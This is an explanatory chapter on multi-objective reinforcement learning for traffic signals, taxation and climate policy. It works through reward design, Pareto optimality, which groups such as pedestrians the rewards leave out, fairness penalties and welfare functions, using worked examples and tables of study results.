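# Reinforcement learning for climate policy, taxation and traffic: designing for stakeholders who disagree

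## Reinforcement learning and public decisions that affect several groups

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act by trial and error, without being given the correct action for each situation. After each action, it receives a number that scores the result, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores over time. Researchers first made the method famous with board games and video games. They have since used it to search for tax schedules and emission paths in simulated economies, and to set speed limits on a real motorway.

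Public decisions such as setting a tax schedule or a speed limit affect people who want different things. Unlike Go, these decisions have no agreed definition of winning, so somebody has to define the score.

### One junction, one reward

*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) uses a single set of traffic lights as an example throughout, and the same example can introduce the basic terms. The *state* is the situation in which the controller must choose, here the number of cars queuing on each approach. An *action* is something the controller can do, such as give green to north–south traffic, give green to east–west traffic, or hold all traffic at red while the junction clears. After each action the junction moves to a new state, partly by chance, because nobody knows how many cars will arrive. The controller also receives a *reward*, here minus the total number of queuing cars, so shorter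 queues score higher. A *learned policy* is the rule that reinforcement learning produces for choosing actions based on what the system observes.

The word "policy" is confusing here because economists use it for a rule set by a government or regulator, while in reinforcement learning it means the system's own decision rule (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Economists use "policy evaluation" to mean studying how people respond when the government changes a rule, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean calculating how well a decision rule scores, usually with the surroundings held fixed. A tax schedule or emissions target that an authority adopts is a *public policy*, which is different from the learned policy that may have proposed it.

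A reward scores one step. The *return* is the total over a whole run, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. Suppose ten cars wait on the north–south road and four on the east–west road, and the rule is to give green to the longer queue. In Röpke's example a green light clears its whole approach, and one new car arrives on each road before the next decision. The total queue then runs 14, 6, 3, 3 and stays at 3. With γ = 0.9 the return is

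$$-14 - 0.9 \times 6 - 0.9^2 \times \frac{3}{1-0.9} = -43.7,$$

where the last term adds up the endless row of threes. If the controller instead starts with east–west green and follows the longer-queue rule from then on, the queue runs 14, 12, 3, 3, and the return falls to −49.1.

The standard objective is to find the learned policy π with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

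Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. A designer who knew the exact probabilities of every arrival could compute the best rule directly. These probabilities are usually unknown, so the system has to estimate from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table with an estimate of the return for each pair of state and action. After every step, it adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, because it cannot estimate the return of an action it has never taken. Larger problems need a neural network in place of the table.

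At a road junction, the discount factor (γ) is more or less a technical setting. With γ = 0.9, a queue ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as a queue now; with 0.99, which Röpke suggests where long-run performance matters, it counts for about nine tenths as much. Over longer periods, choosing the factor means weighing some people against others. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, run a climate model in yearly steps from 2015 to 2300. A factor of 0.99 in such a model would give 2300, when different people will be alive, roughly 6% of the weight of 2015.

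### One return for each road

The figure of −43.7 adds together cars on two roads, and the drivers on those roads are mostly different people. A *stakeholder* is any person, group or region whose outcomes the learned policy changes, whether or not the reward measures those outcomes. Pedestrians waiting to cross at this junction are also stakeholders, but a reward based on car queues leaves them out.

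To keep the two groups of drivers apart, the designer can replace the single reward with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that has one entry for each group: minus the north–south queue and minus the east–west queue. The formula for the return stays the same, except that it now yields a list:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The table splits Röpke's two cases by road and adds a third rule, under which the north–south light never turns red.

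| Rule | North–south return | East–west return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green for the longer queue | −23.3 | −20.4 | −43.7 |
| East–west green first, then the longer queue | −31.8 | −17.3 | −49.1 |
| North–south always green | −19.0 | −130.0 | −149.0 |

Giving green to the longer queue has the best sum, but east–west drivers do better if their light goes green first, and north–south drivers do best if theirs never changes. If each rule had a single score, we could always rank the rules or call them tied. With a list of scores, one for each group, this isn't always possible, because a rule can score higher for one group and lower for another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) explain in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that these lists, called vector returns, give only a partial ordering, so nobody can identify an optimal learned policy without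 further information about priorities.

That information can change which road should get the green light first. Anyone who counts a wait on the east–west road more than about 2.7 times as heavily as a wait on the north–south road should prefer to start with east–west green. They might weight it that way because the east–west road leads to a hospital. Traffic data can show how many ambulances use the road, but not how much their delay should count relative to everyone else's. A *welfare function*, a formula that combines the stakeholders' returns into one number, would rank the options, but somebody has to choose the formula.

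Some comparisons need no such formula. One vector *dominates* another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. A learned policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative dominates it, meaning that no alternative is better for at least one stakeholder without being worse for another. The *Pareto set* contains all the Pareto-optimal learned policies or, in practice, those that a search has found. Discarding the learned policies outside this set requires only the assumption that raising one group's return without lowering any other's is an improvement.

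Pareto-optimality is a weak filter because it rules out waste but does not require fairness. A rule that keeps the north–south light green forever is Pareto-optimal, even though the east–west queue grows by one car every step. Any step without a north–south green adds a car to that road's queue, so every alternative makes north–south drivers worse off, however much it helps east–west drivers.

### Objectives, stakeholders and agents

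The entries of a vector need not belong to different people. In another of Röpke's examples, a traffic authority compares four signal settings by average delay per vehicle and by a safety score out of ten:

- 10 minutes' delay, safety 9
- 8 minutes' delay, safety 7
- 12 minutes' delay, safety 7
- 9 minutes' delay, safety 7.5

The authority can rule out the 12-minute setting because the 8-minute one is just as safe and quicker. The other three are Pareto-optimal. If the authority gives delay (counted as a negative number) a weight of 0.3 and safety a weight of 0.7, the 10-minute setting scores 3.3 and the 8-minute setting scores 2.5. If the weights are swapped, the 10-minute setting scores −4.3 and the 8-minute setting scores −3.5, so the 8-minute setting ranks higher.

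The arithmetic is the same as for the two roads, but the weights have to come from someone different. When the *objectives* are delay and safety, an engineer can show the options to one authority that holds both and ask which it prefers. North–south and east–west drivers are separate stakeholders, and no one person can answer as both. Someone has to decide between them, and needs a reason that the losing side could at least examine.

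Sometimes each objective matters mainly to one group of stakeholders. Hayes and colleagues describe managing a dammed lake to limit both irrigation shortfall and flood risk. Farmers downstream want water stored through winter and spring, while people on the shore want the level kept within bounds. Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice of combining such objectives into one hand-designed reward and adjusting it until the behaviour looks acceptable, partly because engineers must then guess at preferences that a government ought to state. The objection is stronger when the objectives belong to rival groups, because the engineer is then also deciding whose interests prevail.

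In other cases people share an outcome but disagree about its value. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of friends who choose a holiday together. They all get the same cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums, but each friend values that combination differently. A reward with one entry per objective may therefore not represent the stakeholders' interests.

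An *agent* is a unit that observes, acts and learns, and a designer can use one or many for the same task. Röpke gives figures for two neighbouring junctions, each with its own learning controller that chooses a short or a long green phase. Average delay is 20 at both junctions if both choose short, and 30 at both if both choose long. If one chooses long and the other short, delay is 15 at the first and 25 at the second. Controllers that each minimise their own delay will settle on one long phase and one short. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by changing alone. They will not settle on two short phases, because either could cut its own delay by 5 by switching to long.

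A single operator that minimises total delay would have no reason to prefer the even case to the uneven one, because the total is 40 in both. Splitting control among several agents can thus change who waits, but putting one operator in charge does not by itself make the outcome fair. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) note that when agents have conflicting rewards there is in general no single optimal solution, even in theory. Rădulescu and colleagues observe that when all the agents share one reward and one way of valuing it, a designer could in principle replace them with a single agent that chooses every action. The extra agents divide up the work but add no new interests. The obstacle to replacing them is the number of joint choices, which is about 10²⁵ for twelve agents with 121 options each.

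Studies of taxation, climate policy and traffic combine objectives, stakeholders and agents in different ways. In the AI Economist, a simulated economy that Rawat reviews, taxpayers with their own rewards learn alongside a *planner*, the learning system that plays the government, but the planner maximises a single number. Biswas and colleagues use twelve regional agents and two objectives, lower global temperature and higher global output. Every region receives the same reward, so the reward doesn't show how any particular region fares. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat 67 speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville as agents. Their reward weighs three objectives but doesn't measure outcomes separately for any group of drivers.

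### Exploring, advising and controlling

How much a mistake in the reward matters depends on how people use the learned policy. Rawat distinguishes training, in which the system's parameters change, from execution, in which a finished rule makes decisions. Rawat also observes that in most reinforcement learning research, the system is trained in a *simulator*, a computer model of the traffic, economy or climate.

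Some of that work is only exploratory. *Margin Play* (2026) models oil development on Brazil's Equatorial Margin with six institutional agents, each with a legally grounded objective, and gives the environmental regulator a reward directly opposed to the oil operator's. Nobody decides to drill based on a training run, so the danger is that a reader will assume something true of the model is also true of the country. Rawat similarly calls the AI Economist's result suggestive rather than decisive, because its ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on taxpayers responding only in the ways the model allows.

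Rădulescu and colleagues describe a "decision support scenario" in which the person choosing cannot write down an exact formula for trade-offs but can pick from a set of worked-out alternatives. Their example is a patient who weighs the chance of a cure against side effects. This arrangement suits public decisions because it leaves the ranking to an official instead of an engineer. The fit is imperfect because the patient chooses for herself, whereas an official chooses for people who may object. The official can also pick only from the options the search found, scored by what the reward measured. If the reward doesn't measure effects on a group, every option may be bad for that group and the scores won't show it.

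When a reinforcement learning system controls a process live, no person makes each decision. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast systems that support identifiable decisions by doctors or lawyers, where someone can check every case, with systems that run a large process through hundreds of small decisions in a short time. Oversight of the second kind has to come from limits built in beforehand, monitoring, or review after the fact. Whoever wrote the reward chose the trade-off between disagreeing stakeholders once, and the system applies it at every step without anyone deciding again.

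Traffic is the only one of the three domains where reinforcement learning has controlled a live system. The Interstate 24 system has set speed limits on a 17-mile stretch since 8 March 2024, and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months. The tax and climate work is still exploratory. Biswas and colleagues want to show policymakers the trade-offs in climate policy and inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, but their results come from simulation.

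Reinforcement learning has gone furthest in traffic. Part of the reason is surely that the effects of a bad speed limit show up within minutes, while those of a bad emissions path take decades. It probably also matters that a motorway has a single operator who can decide how much lost time added safety is worth, whereas no organisation has that kind of authority over the world's emissions.

Disagreement over the reward can change how a system is designed. At the junction, with the same queues and the same discount factor, the better rule depended on how much a wait on the east–west road counted. Similar disagreements may also affect what to measure, how simulated taxpayers and regions behave, the standard for passing a test, and who has the right to alter the reward after launch.

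## Deciding whose outcomes the reward measures: traffic signals

The reward at Röpke's junction was based on car queues, so it left pedestrians out before anyone had asked how long they should wait. This can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer needs a number for the reward, and the detectors in the road already count vehicles, so the reward ends up measuring only drivers' outcomes.

### What the usual rewards count

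Most learned signal controllers use queue length, waiting time, throughput or pressure, alone or in some mixture.

Queue length is the number of vehicles waiting, so a bus with 40 people aboard counts the same as a car with only a driver, and a vehicle that has waited four minutes counts the same as one that has just pulled up.

Waiting time adds up the seconds that each vehicle stands still, so a long wait counts more than a short one. A 200-second wait for one driver still counts the same as ten-second waits for twenty drivers, and the measure still counts vehicles instead of the people in them.

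Throughput is the number of vehicles that get through the junction in a given time. Rewarding it favours roads with a steady stream of traffic. Stopping the main road for a single car on a side road loses several crossings and gains one, so drivers on quiet roads wait longer.

Pressure compares the queue before the junction with the queue after it. *SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) divides each queue by the number of vehicles that fit in the detection zone, then subtracts the outgoing figure from the incoming one. If 12 of 20 places are full on the main road and 4 of 20 on its exit, the pressure is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. One car on a side road of the same size, with an empty exit, has a pressure of 0.05. A controller that always serves the highest pressure will keep that car waiting for as long as the main road keeps refilling. Using pressure helps to stop a queue from blocking the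 next junction, but it again makes people on quiet roads wait longer.

In their usual form, none of these measures includes pedestrians. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on reinforcement learning for groups of junctions and found two that had pedestrians in the reward. One used a weighted mix of six factors, including pedestrian waiting time, and the other counted delayed travellers, whether on foot or in vehicles. Of the remaining papers, twelve used only vehicle queue length. Two included vehicle emissions, which is about as close as any came to measuring something that matters to people who live beside the road.

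Three of the four researchers later extended the review to 45 papers in *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (Zhang, Nassir and Haghani, 2026) and still found only two that included pedestrians. The papers come from leading journals and conferences, so the count reflects what researchers study more than how signals work on real streets. Real signals may also focus on vehicles, though. The researchers note that SCATS, an adaptive signal system used in many cities, mainly handles vehicles and often needs changes to accommodate pedestrians and cyclists.

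### A bus, ten cars and fifteen pedestrians

Suppose a bus with 40 passengers (not counting the driver) waits on one approach, 10 cars with one occupant each wait on another, and 15 pedestrians want to cross. Each group needs its own 20 seconds of green and waits until that green begins.

Each second of waiting adds 1 second of vehicle delay for the bus, 10 for the cars and 0 for the pedestrians, so a controller that minimises vehicle delay serves the cars first and the bus second. The same wait adds 40 seconds of person delay for the bus, 10 for the cars and 15 for the pedestrians, so a controller that minimises person delay serves the bus first, then the pedestrians, then the cars.

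| Order of green | Bus waits | Cars wait | Pedestrians wait | Vehicle delay | Person delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, bus, pedestrians | 20 s | 0 s | 40 s | 20 vehicle-seconds | 1,400 person-seconds |
| Bus, pedestrians, cars | 0 s | 40 s | 20 s | 400 vehicle-seconds | 700 person-seconds |

Changing the measure halves person delay but makes vehicle delay twenty times as large. An engineer who reported only one column could present either order as a large improvement.

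If the reward measures only vehicle delay, pedestrians get a green in this example only because the example requires one for everybody. Without that requirement, letting them cross would not improve the reward while new cars kept arriving. On real streets, pedestrians often cross while parallel traffic has a green, or because a fixed rule guarantees them time, and neither depends on the reward.

How much green time each group needs also matters. If the ten cars could clear in 10 seconds while the pedestrians still needed 20, serving the cars first would delay the pedestrians by 15 × 10 = 150 person-seconds. Serving the pedestrians first would delay the drivers by 10 × 20 = 200 person-seconds. The cars would now go first, although they carry fewer people. Minimizing person delay puts people who cross slowly at a disadvantage, because serving them takes more green time.

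### Counting people on Elgin Street

Zhang and colleagues built a controller to reduce person delay and tested it on a simulated corridor of three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne. The controller receives the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicles in each lane, the number of people aboard, and the number of pedestrians at each of eight waiting zones per junction. It also receives each signal's current phase, which is the set of movements that have green together.

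The signals run through four phases, and the controller plans two at a time. For each junction, it chooses the share of green time that goes to the first of the two phases, from 2% to 98% in steps of two percentage points (49 options). It then chooses how long the two phases last in total, from 30 to 70 seconds, for the whole corridor. In one example, the shared duration is 51 seconds. One junction splits it into 15 and 26 seconds of green, and the remaining 10 seconds go to amber and all-red intervals. Every green lasts at least 10 seconds, whatever split the controller picks.

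Three local choices and one shared choice make about 4.8 million combinations, too many to score one by one. The neural network therefore scores the options for each choice separately, which takes only 188 scores, and the controller picks the best option in each set. All the choices learn from the same reward:

$$r_t = -\left(w_{\text{veh}} N_t^{\text{veh}} + w_{\text{ped}} N_t^{\text{ped}}\right)$$

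Here $N_t^{\text{veh}}$ is the number of people in vehicles moving slower than 5 km/h, and $N_t^{\text{ped}}$ is the number of pedestrians waiting to cross. Both weights are 1, so everyone counts the same, which is what the team means by equity.

The team compared the Elgin Street controller with nine others in seven traffic scenarios, running each scenario 20 times. It had the lowest total delay in all seven. It reduced total delay relative to the strongest method from outside the project by between 2.75%, when the road was nearly full, and 19.55%, when there were no pedestrians. The table compares it with CMRM, another group's learned controller, which usually gave pedestrians the shortest waits. Each cell gives the Elgin Street controller's result first and CMRM's second, in seconds.

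| Scenario | Delay per traveller | Delay per vehicle | Wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 87.0 / 125.8 | 98.4 / 156.3 | 77.2 / 45.8 |
| Rush hour | 100.8 / 142.6 | 133.7 / 238.4 | 72.0 / 56.7 |
| Morning school traffic | 94.5 / 151.0 | 111.4 / 206.7 | 78.1 / 56.0 |
| Afternoon school traffic | 71.4 / 128.3 | 79.4 / 165.7 | 85.8 / 55.8 |
| Near saturation | 100.5 / 112.8 | 191.8 / 252.9 | 63.4 / 43.6 |
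| Moderate, then heavy | 114.0 / 141.6 | 196.6 / 299.0 | 56.2 / 47.7 |
| No pedestrians | 70.7 / 156.4 | 76.4 / 176.6 | – |

Average delay fell, and people in vehicles gained most. In every scenario that included pedestrians, they waited 8 to 31 seconds longer than under CMRM. According to Zhang and colleagues, this happened because far more people were in vehicles than on foot, so total delay fell fastest when the controller helped vehicles.

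Whether pedestrians were worse off depends on which controller is used for comparison. Under a conventional fixed timing plan, which the team set from vehicle volumes alone, pedestrians' average waits ranged from 205 to 349 seconds. Waits that long are hard to explain with an ordinary fixed cycle, even for someone who crosses two or three times, so the comparison with other learned controllers probably deserves more weight.

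The team also tried its controller without the separate scoring of local and shared choices, keeping the reward the same. In the off-peak scenario, this version had higher total delay, but pedestrians waited 51 seconds instead of 77. The same happened in the other two scenarios where the team tried this version. The full controller was better at optimising a reward that counted everyone equally, and this made pedestrians, the smaller group, wait longer.

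Even the training settings greatly affected how long pedestrians waited. In the off-peak scenario, raising the learning rate (the size of each training update) from 0.0001 to 0.001 barely changed delay per traveller, from 87 seconds to 85, but cut the average pedestrian wait from 77 seconds to 49. An engineer comparing the two runs by overall delay would consider them nearly equal, and might unknowingly decide how long pedestrians wait.

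A designer who counts people equally must still decide whom to count. The follow-up by Zhang, Nassir and Haghani adds trams and gives every traveller in a car, bus or tram the same weight, but leaves pedestrians out of the reward. Tram passengers' waits fell fairly consistently, while the results for bus passengers varied more between scenarios.

### Limiting the longest waits

Counting each person's delay equally does not limit how long any one person waits. One person held for five minutes adds 300 person-seconds to the total delay, and so do 30 people held for ten seconds each. Zhang and colleagues report only totals and averages, so the longest wait on Elgin Street is unknown.

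A low average wait can hide long waits on some approaches to a junction. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs under ordinary traffic lights. The average wait was 7.09 seconds, but at least one approach had an average wait above 60 seconds throughout the 500 seconds measured. They call such a period "starvation" and record the longest one.

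Their alternative has no traffic lights. It mixes human drivers with robot vehicles, which learn when to stop and when to enter a junction, and the human drivers behind them have to follow. Each robot vehicle earns reward for clearing its own queue and loses some for entering when a conflict is likely. It also pays a penalty proportional to the variance of the queue lengths on all eight approaches:

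$$r_{\text{parity}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

Fairness here means equal queues. When robot vehicles made up 90% of traffic, the longest starvation spell was 139.5 seconds under a new controller with a fairness penalty, compared with 374.8 seconds under an earlier learned controller without one. The average wait also fell, to 3.71 seconds. But the new controller also received warnings of likely conflicts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

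Equal queue lengths do not guarantee equal waiting times. A lone car on a quiet road forms a short queue no matter how long it has waited, and the quickest way to reduce the variance in queue length is to serve the longest queue. The penalty could in principle make that driver wait longer, although starvation fell in these simulations.

The drawbacks appeared when Islam and Li added a second system that sends robot vehicles to junctions that have too few of them. With 40% robot vehicles, more vehicles got through each junction, but the average wait rose from 5.69 to 5.85 seconds and the longest starvation spell rose from 242.5 to 281 seconds. Moving scarce robots to one junction seems to have left others without enough. Pedestrians do not appear in the reward or the results.

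A different approach is to put the longest wait into the reward directly, as Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, did for a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. One learned controller runs a junction and seven pedestrian crossings between junctions. For vehicles and pedestrians separately, the team multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait among them and scales the result to get a figure, Q. It combines the seven crossings into one Q for each group, and the reward is

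$$R = -\left(e^{Q_{\text{veh}}^{\text{junction}}}+e^{Q_{\text{ped}}^{\text{junction}}}+e^{Q_{\text{veh}}^{\text{crossings}}}+e^{Q_{\text{ped}}^{\text{crossings}}}\right)$$

The exponential penalizes bad cases heavily. The penalty grows by 4.7 when Q rises from 1 to 2, and by 34.5 when Q rises from 3 to 4. Fairness in this design means that neither group should have a long queue with a long wait.

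The scaling gives vehicles more weight than pedestrians. At the junction, the team divides the vehicle figure by 8 and the pedestrian figure by 10, constants it chose by experiment. If equal numbers of vehicles and pedestrians wait equally long, the vehicles' Q is 25% higher, and the exponential widens the gap. A bus still counts as one vehicle, however many passengers it carries.

At the recorded level of demand, the learned controller cut the average wait from 5.9 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.1 for pedestrians, and from 31.3 to 20.8 for vehicles. Both averages could fall because the old timing wasted so much green time. It kept each direction green for 90 seconds, although a vehicle arrived only about every 18 seconds. The learned controller changed its signals more than five times as often as the fixed-time one.

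The real campus has no signals at the seven crossings, where pedestrians have right of way. Adding signals left average waits practically unchanged for both groups at the recorded demand. Signals would add protection from conflicts over right of way, which rose to an average of 28.1 at the unsignalised crossings when demand was two and a half times the recorded level.

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the exponential itself helped, by keeping the crossings fixed and comparing the exponential version with the plain product of queue and longest wait. The exponential cut the longest wait by 31.8% for vehicles and 17.8% for pedestrians, and total waiting by 54.6% and 15.1% respectively. A penalty that grew linearly cut the longest pedestrian wait by only 1%. This is better evidence than the comparison with fixed timing because only the reward changed, though it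 comes from ten simulation runs on one campus.

Traffic signals can be made fairer without reinforcement learning. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to SCATS and its British counterpart SCOOT, which together control more than 60,000 junctions. These systems give extra green to whichever phase uses its existing green most fully, usually the main road's. The first change reduces that extra green when vehicles on the opposing road have built up a lot of waiting time. The second gives a driver who has just missed a green the next one a little early, then returns that time to the other road in the following cycle.

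Riehl and colleagues judge fairness in four ways. They use the longest delay, total travel time, average delay and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same delay and approaches 1 as a few people bear nearly all of it. The results come from 20 simulations of five junctions in the German town of Esslingen:

| Controller | Gini coefficient | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
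| Standard SCOOT/SCATS | 0.509 | 878 s | 127 s |
| With waiting-time penalty | 0.499 | 852 s | 114 s |
| With early green | 0.496 | 808 s | 129 s |
| Highest pressure first | 0.577 | 1,247 s | 145 s |

The last row supports the concern about quiet roads, since side roads did especially badly under pressure control. The other rows are harder to trust. A separate breakdown by road shows average delay under the waiting-time penalty rising from 135 to 143 seconds on the main road and from 141 to 144 on side roads. An overall average of 114 seconds cannot come from two groups that average 143 and 144, so it is unclear whether average delay fell or rose, and who was worse off. For early green, the breakdown shows even longer average delays, of 167 seconds or more on both kinds of road. Like most of the field, the study measures vehicles, although its simulation includes 11 bus lines.

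### Putting the priorities into words

In all the designs above, somebody writes the reward as a formula. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, instead state the goal in ordinary language and have an AI model judge which traffic serves it better. Their system describes two short stretches of simulated traffic in text and asks a small language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, to choose between them. The system discards a pair if the model answers that it is unsure, which happened for 44% of pairs. A second model then learns a reward that scores the preferred stretches higher, and a signal controller trains on that reward. Each run used about 20,000 judgements and cost between 10 and 20 US cents.

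In this arrangement, what counts as fair depends on how the language model interprets its instructions. The researchers tested this at a junction with equal demand in both directions. When they asked for balance, throughput was almost equal. When they asked the model to "prioritise" north–south traffic because of buses, that direction's share rose to 58%. When they asked it to "ensure" high north–south throughput because of possible emergency vehicles, the share reached 77%. They changed the verb and the reason together, so the test can't separate their effects.

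The instructions contained no percentages. Since demand was equal, a 77% share means that at most about 30% of east–west vehicles got through. An official who approved the sentence about emergency vehicles might well have rejected that number. Zhao and colleagues report throughput for this test but not delay, so the change in average delay is unknown.

In a separate test, they asked for lower emissions with little loss of throughput. Traffic under the resulting controller emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 under the best of nine hand-tuned weighted sums. The method avoids that tuning but produces slightly higher emissions. It does not let the reward cover more people, because the text descriptions list vehicles, queues and emissions but not pedestrians. Payra and colleagues use a language model more narrowly, to turn an operator's written instructions into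 numerical priorities for a controller whose other objectives already have formulas.

### Listing the people affected

A designer can list the affected groups before choosing any measure, using the gaps in these studies as a guide.

1. Visit the site and list people by what they are trying to do, without looking at the detector plan. At a junction this means drivers on each approach, bus passengers both aboard and at the stop, pedestrians at each crossing, cyclists, ambulance patients and nearby residents. Add people who avoid the junction because it is hard to cross. They have no recorded delay, so an average will never include them.

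2. Beside each group, write down which sensor detects it, at what range and in what unit. The Charlotte controller detects vehicles up to 100 metres away but pedestrians only within 5 to 10 metres, so it may miss part of a crowd at the kerb. Then check that each group on the list also appears in the reward. The Elgin Street team's diagram of road users includes cyclists, but its reward does not.

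3. Find out whom the data cleaning removed. Poudel and colleagues estimated pedestrian demand from campus Wi-Fi records and excluded devices that appeared on fewer than three days a month, 11.81% of the dataset. That suits a study of typical campus travel, but it drops visitors, who probably know the crossings least. People without a connected device were never in the data.

4. Split any group whose members need different things from the signal. The fixed-time plan in Charlotte allows nine seconds to clear a 32-foot crossing, which assumes a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second and steps off at the last permitted moment will still be in the road almost four seconds after that time runs out. Average pedestrian delay does not record this.

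5. For each group that still has no measurement, add a sensor, schedule regular counts by hand, or set a protection that works without detection, such as a minimum crossing time or a maximum red that the controller cannot override. If none of these is possible, record the gap and the name of the official who accepted it.

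## Combining several groups' outcomes into one objective

Most reinforcement learning methods can maximise only one number, so after measuring the return for each affected group, the designer needs a welfare function to combine those returns into one.

Suppose a city is choosing between three learned policies for a junction. Each has separate scores for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians, and higher is better.

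| Learned policy | Drivers | Bus passengers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the three dominates another, so discarding wasteful options doesn't help.

### Weighted sums, p-means and the generalised Gini function

The *weighted sum* multiplies each group's return by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$W(\mathbf V)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i V_i$$

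Here $V_i$ is the return of group $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Equal weights of one third give the average, which is highest for A because the drivers' 10 makes up for the pedestrians' 1. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) points out that with equal weights, (10, 0) even beats (4, 4).

The *generalised p-mean* has a setting, p, that controls how much low scores count:

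$$M_p(\mathbf V)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The scores must be positive. At p = 1 the p-mean is the plain average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, $(V_1V_2\cdots V_n)^{1/n}$, called *Nash welfare* after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximises a product. As p approaches minus infinity, the p-mean becomes the lowest score, so maximising it means helping whichever group is worst off. At p = −10, A scores 1.12, just above its lowest score, the pedestrians' 1.

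*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) reports that p-means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a standard list of axioms, including symmetry, which means that swapping two groups' scores does not change the welfare value. Some papers, such as *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), describe the same family using α = 1 − p, so α = 0 gives the average and a very large α gives the worst-off rule.

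The *generalised Gini function* sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the largest weight:

$$G_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf V)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j V_{(j)},\qquad V_{(1)}\le\dots\le V_{(n)},\quad w_1\ge\dots\ge w_n$$

Unlike a weighted sum, which fixes each group's weight, this method gives the largest weight to whichever group is doing worst, so that weight can move from pedestrians to drivers if drivers become the worst-off group. Equal weights give the average again, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives the worst-off rule.

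| Welfare function | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 5.00 | 4.67 | 4.00 | A |
| Nash (p = 0) | 3.42 | 4.48 | 4.00 | B |
| Worst-off (p = −∞) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | C |
| Gini, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 4.00 | B |

The city may not need to settle on an exact p, because B wins for every value between about −2.5 and 0.75. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p sometimes lead to very different learned policies, so they build portfolios that cover the whole range. The Gini result is less robust, since C beats B by 4.0 to 3.9 when the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

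All of these functions except the average favour equality in some form. Economists state one version as the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which says that moving a point from a better-off group to a worse-off one should raise welfare, as long as the two don't swap places. Moving one point from drivers to pedestrians under A gives (9, 4, 2). The average stays at 5, while the product of the scores rises from 40 to 72. Real signals rarely allow a one-for-one transfer. Going from A to B takes 4 points from drivers and gives the other two groups 3 between them, and the principle doesn't tell the city how much total benefit to give up for a more equal result.

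### How the choice depends on units

The scores in the example have no stated units. If they are minutes saved per crossing, a colleague who recorded pedestrians' savings per round trip instead would double the pedestrians' scores. Measuring pedestrians' improvement from an older, slower set of signals could add 10 to each of their scores. Neither change affects how the junction works.

| Pedestrians' scores under A, B, C | Average | Nash | Worst-off |
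|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 (original) | A | B | C |
| 2, 6, 8 (doubled) | B | B | B |
| 11, 13, 14 (plus 10) | A | A | B |

Doubling pedestrians' scores has the same effect as doubling their weight in the average, so B now has the highest average. B also becomes the choice under the worst-off rule, because its lowest score is now 5 and C's is still 4. B still has the highest Nash product, because doubling one group's scores doubles all three products.

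Adding 10 raises all three totals equally, so the average still selects A. Nash switches to A because it depends on ratios. Before the addition, B gave pedestrians three times as much as A did, but afterwards it gives them only 18% more. The generalised Gini function's choice changes in both cases. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it selects C at first, B after the doubling and A after the addition.

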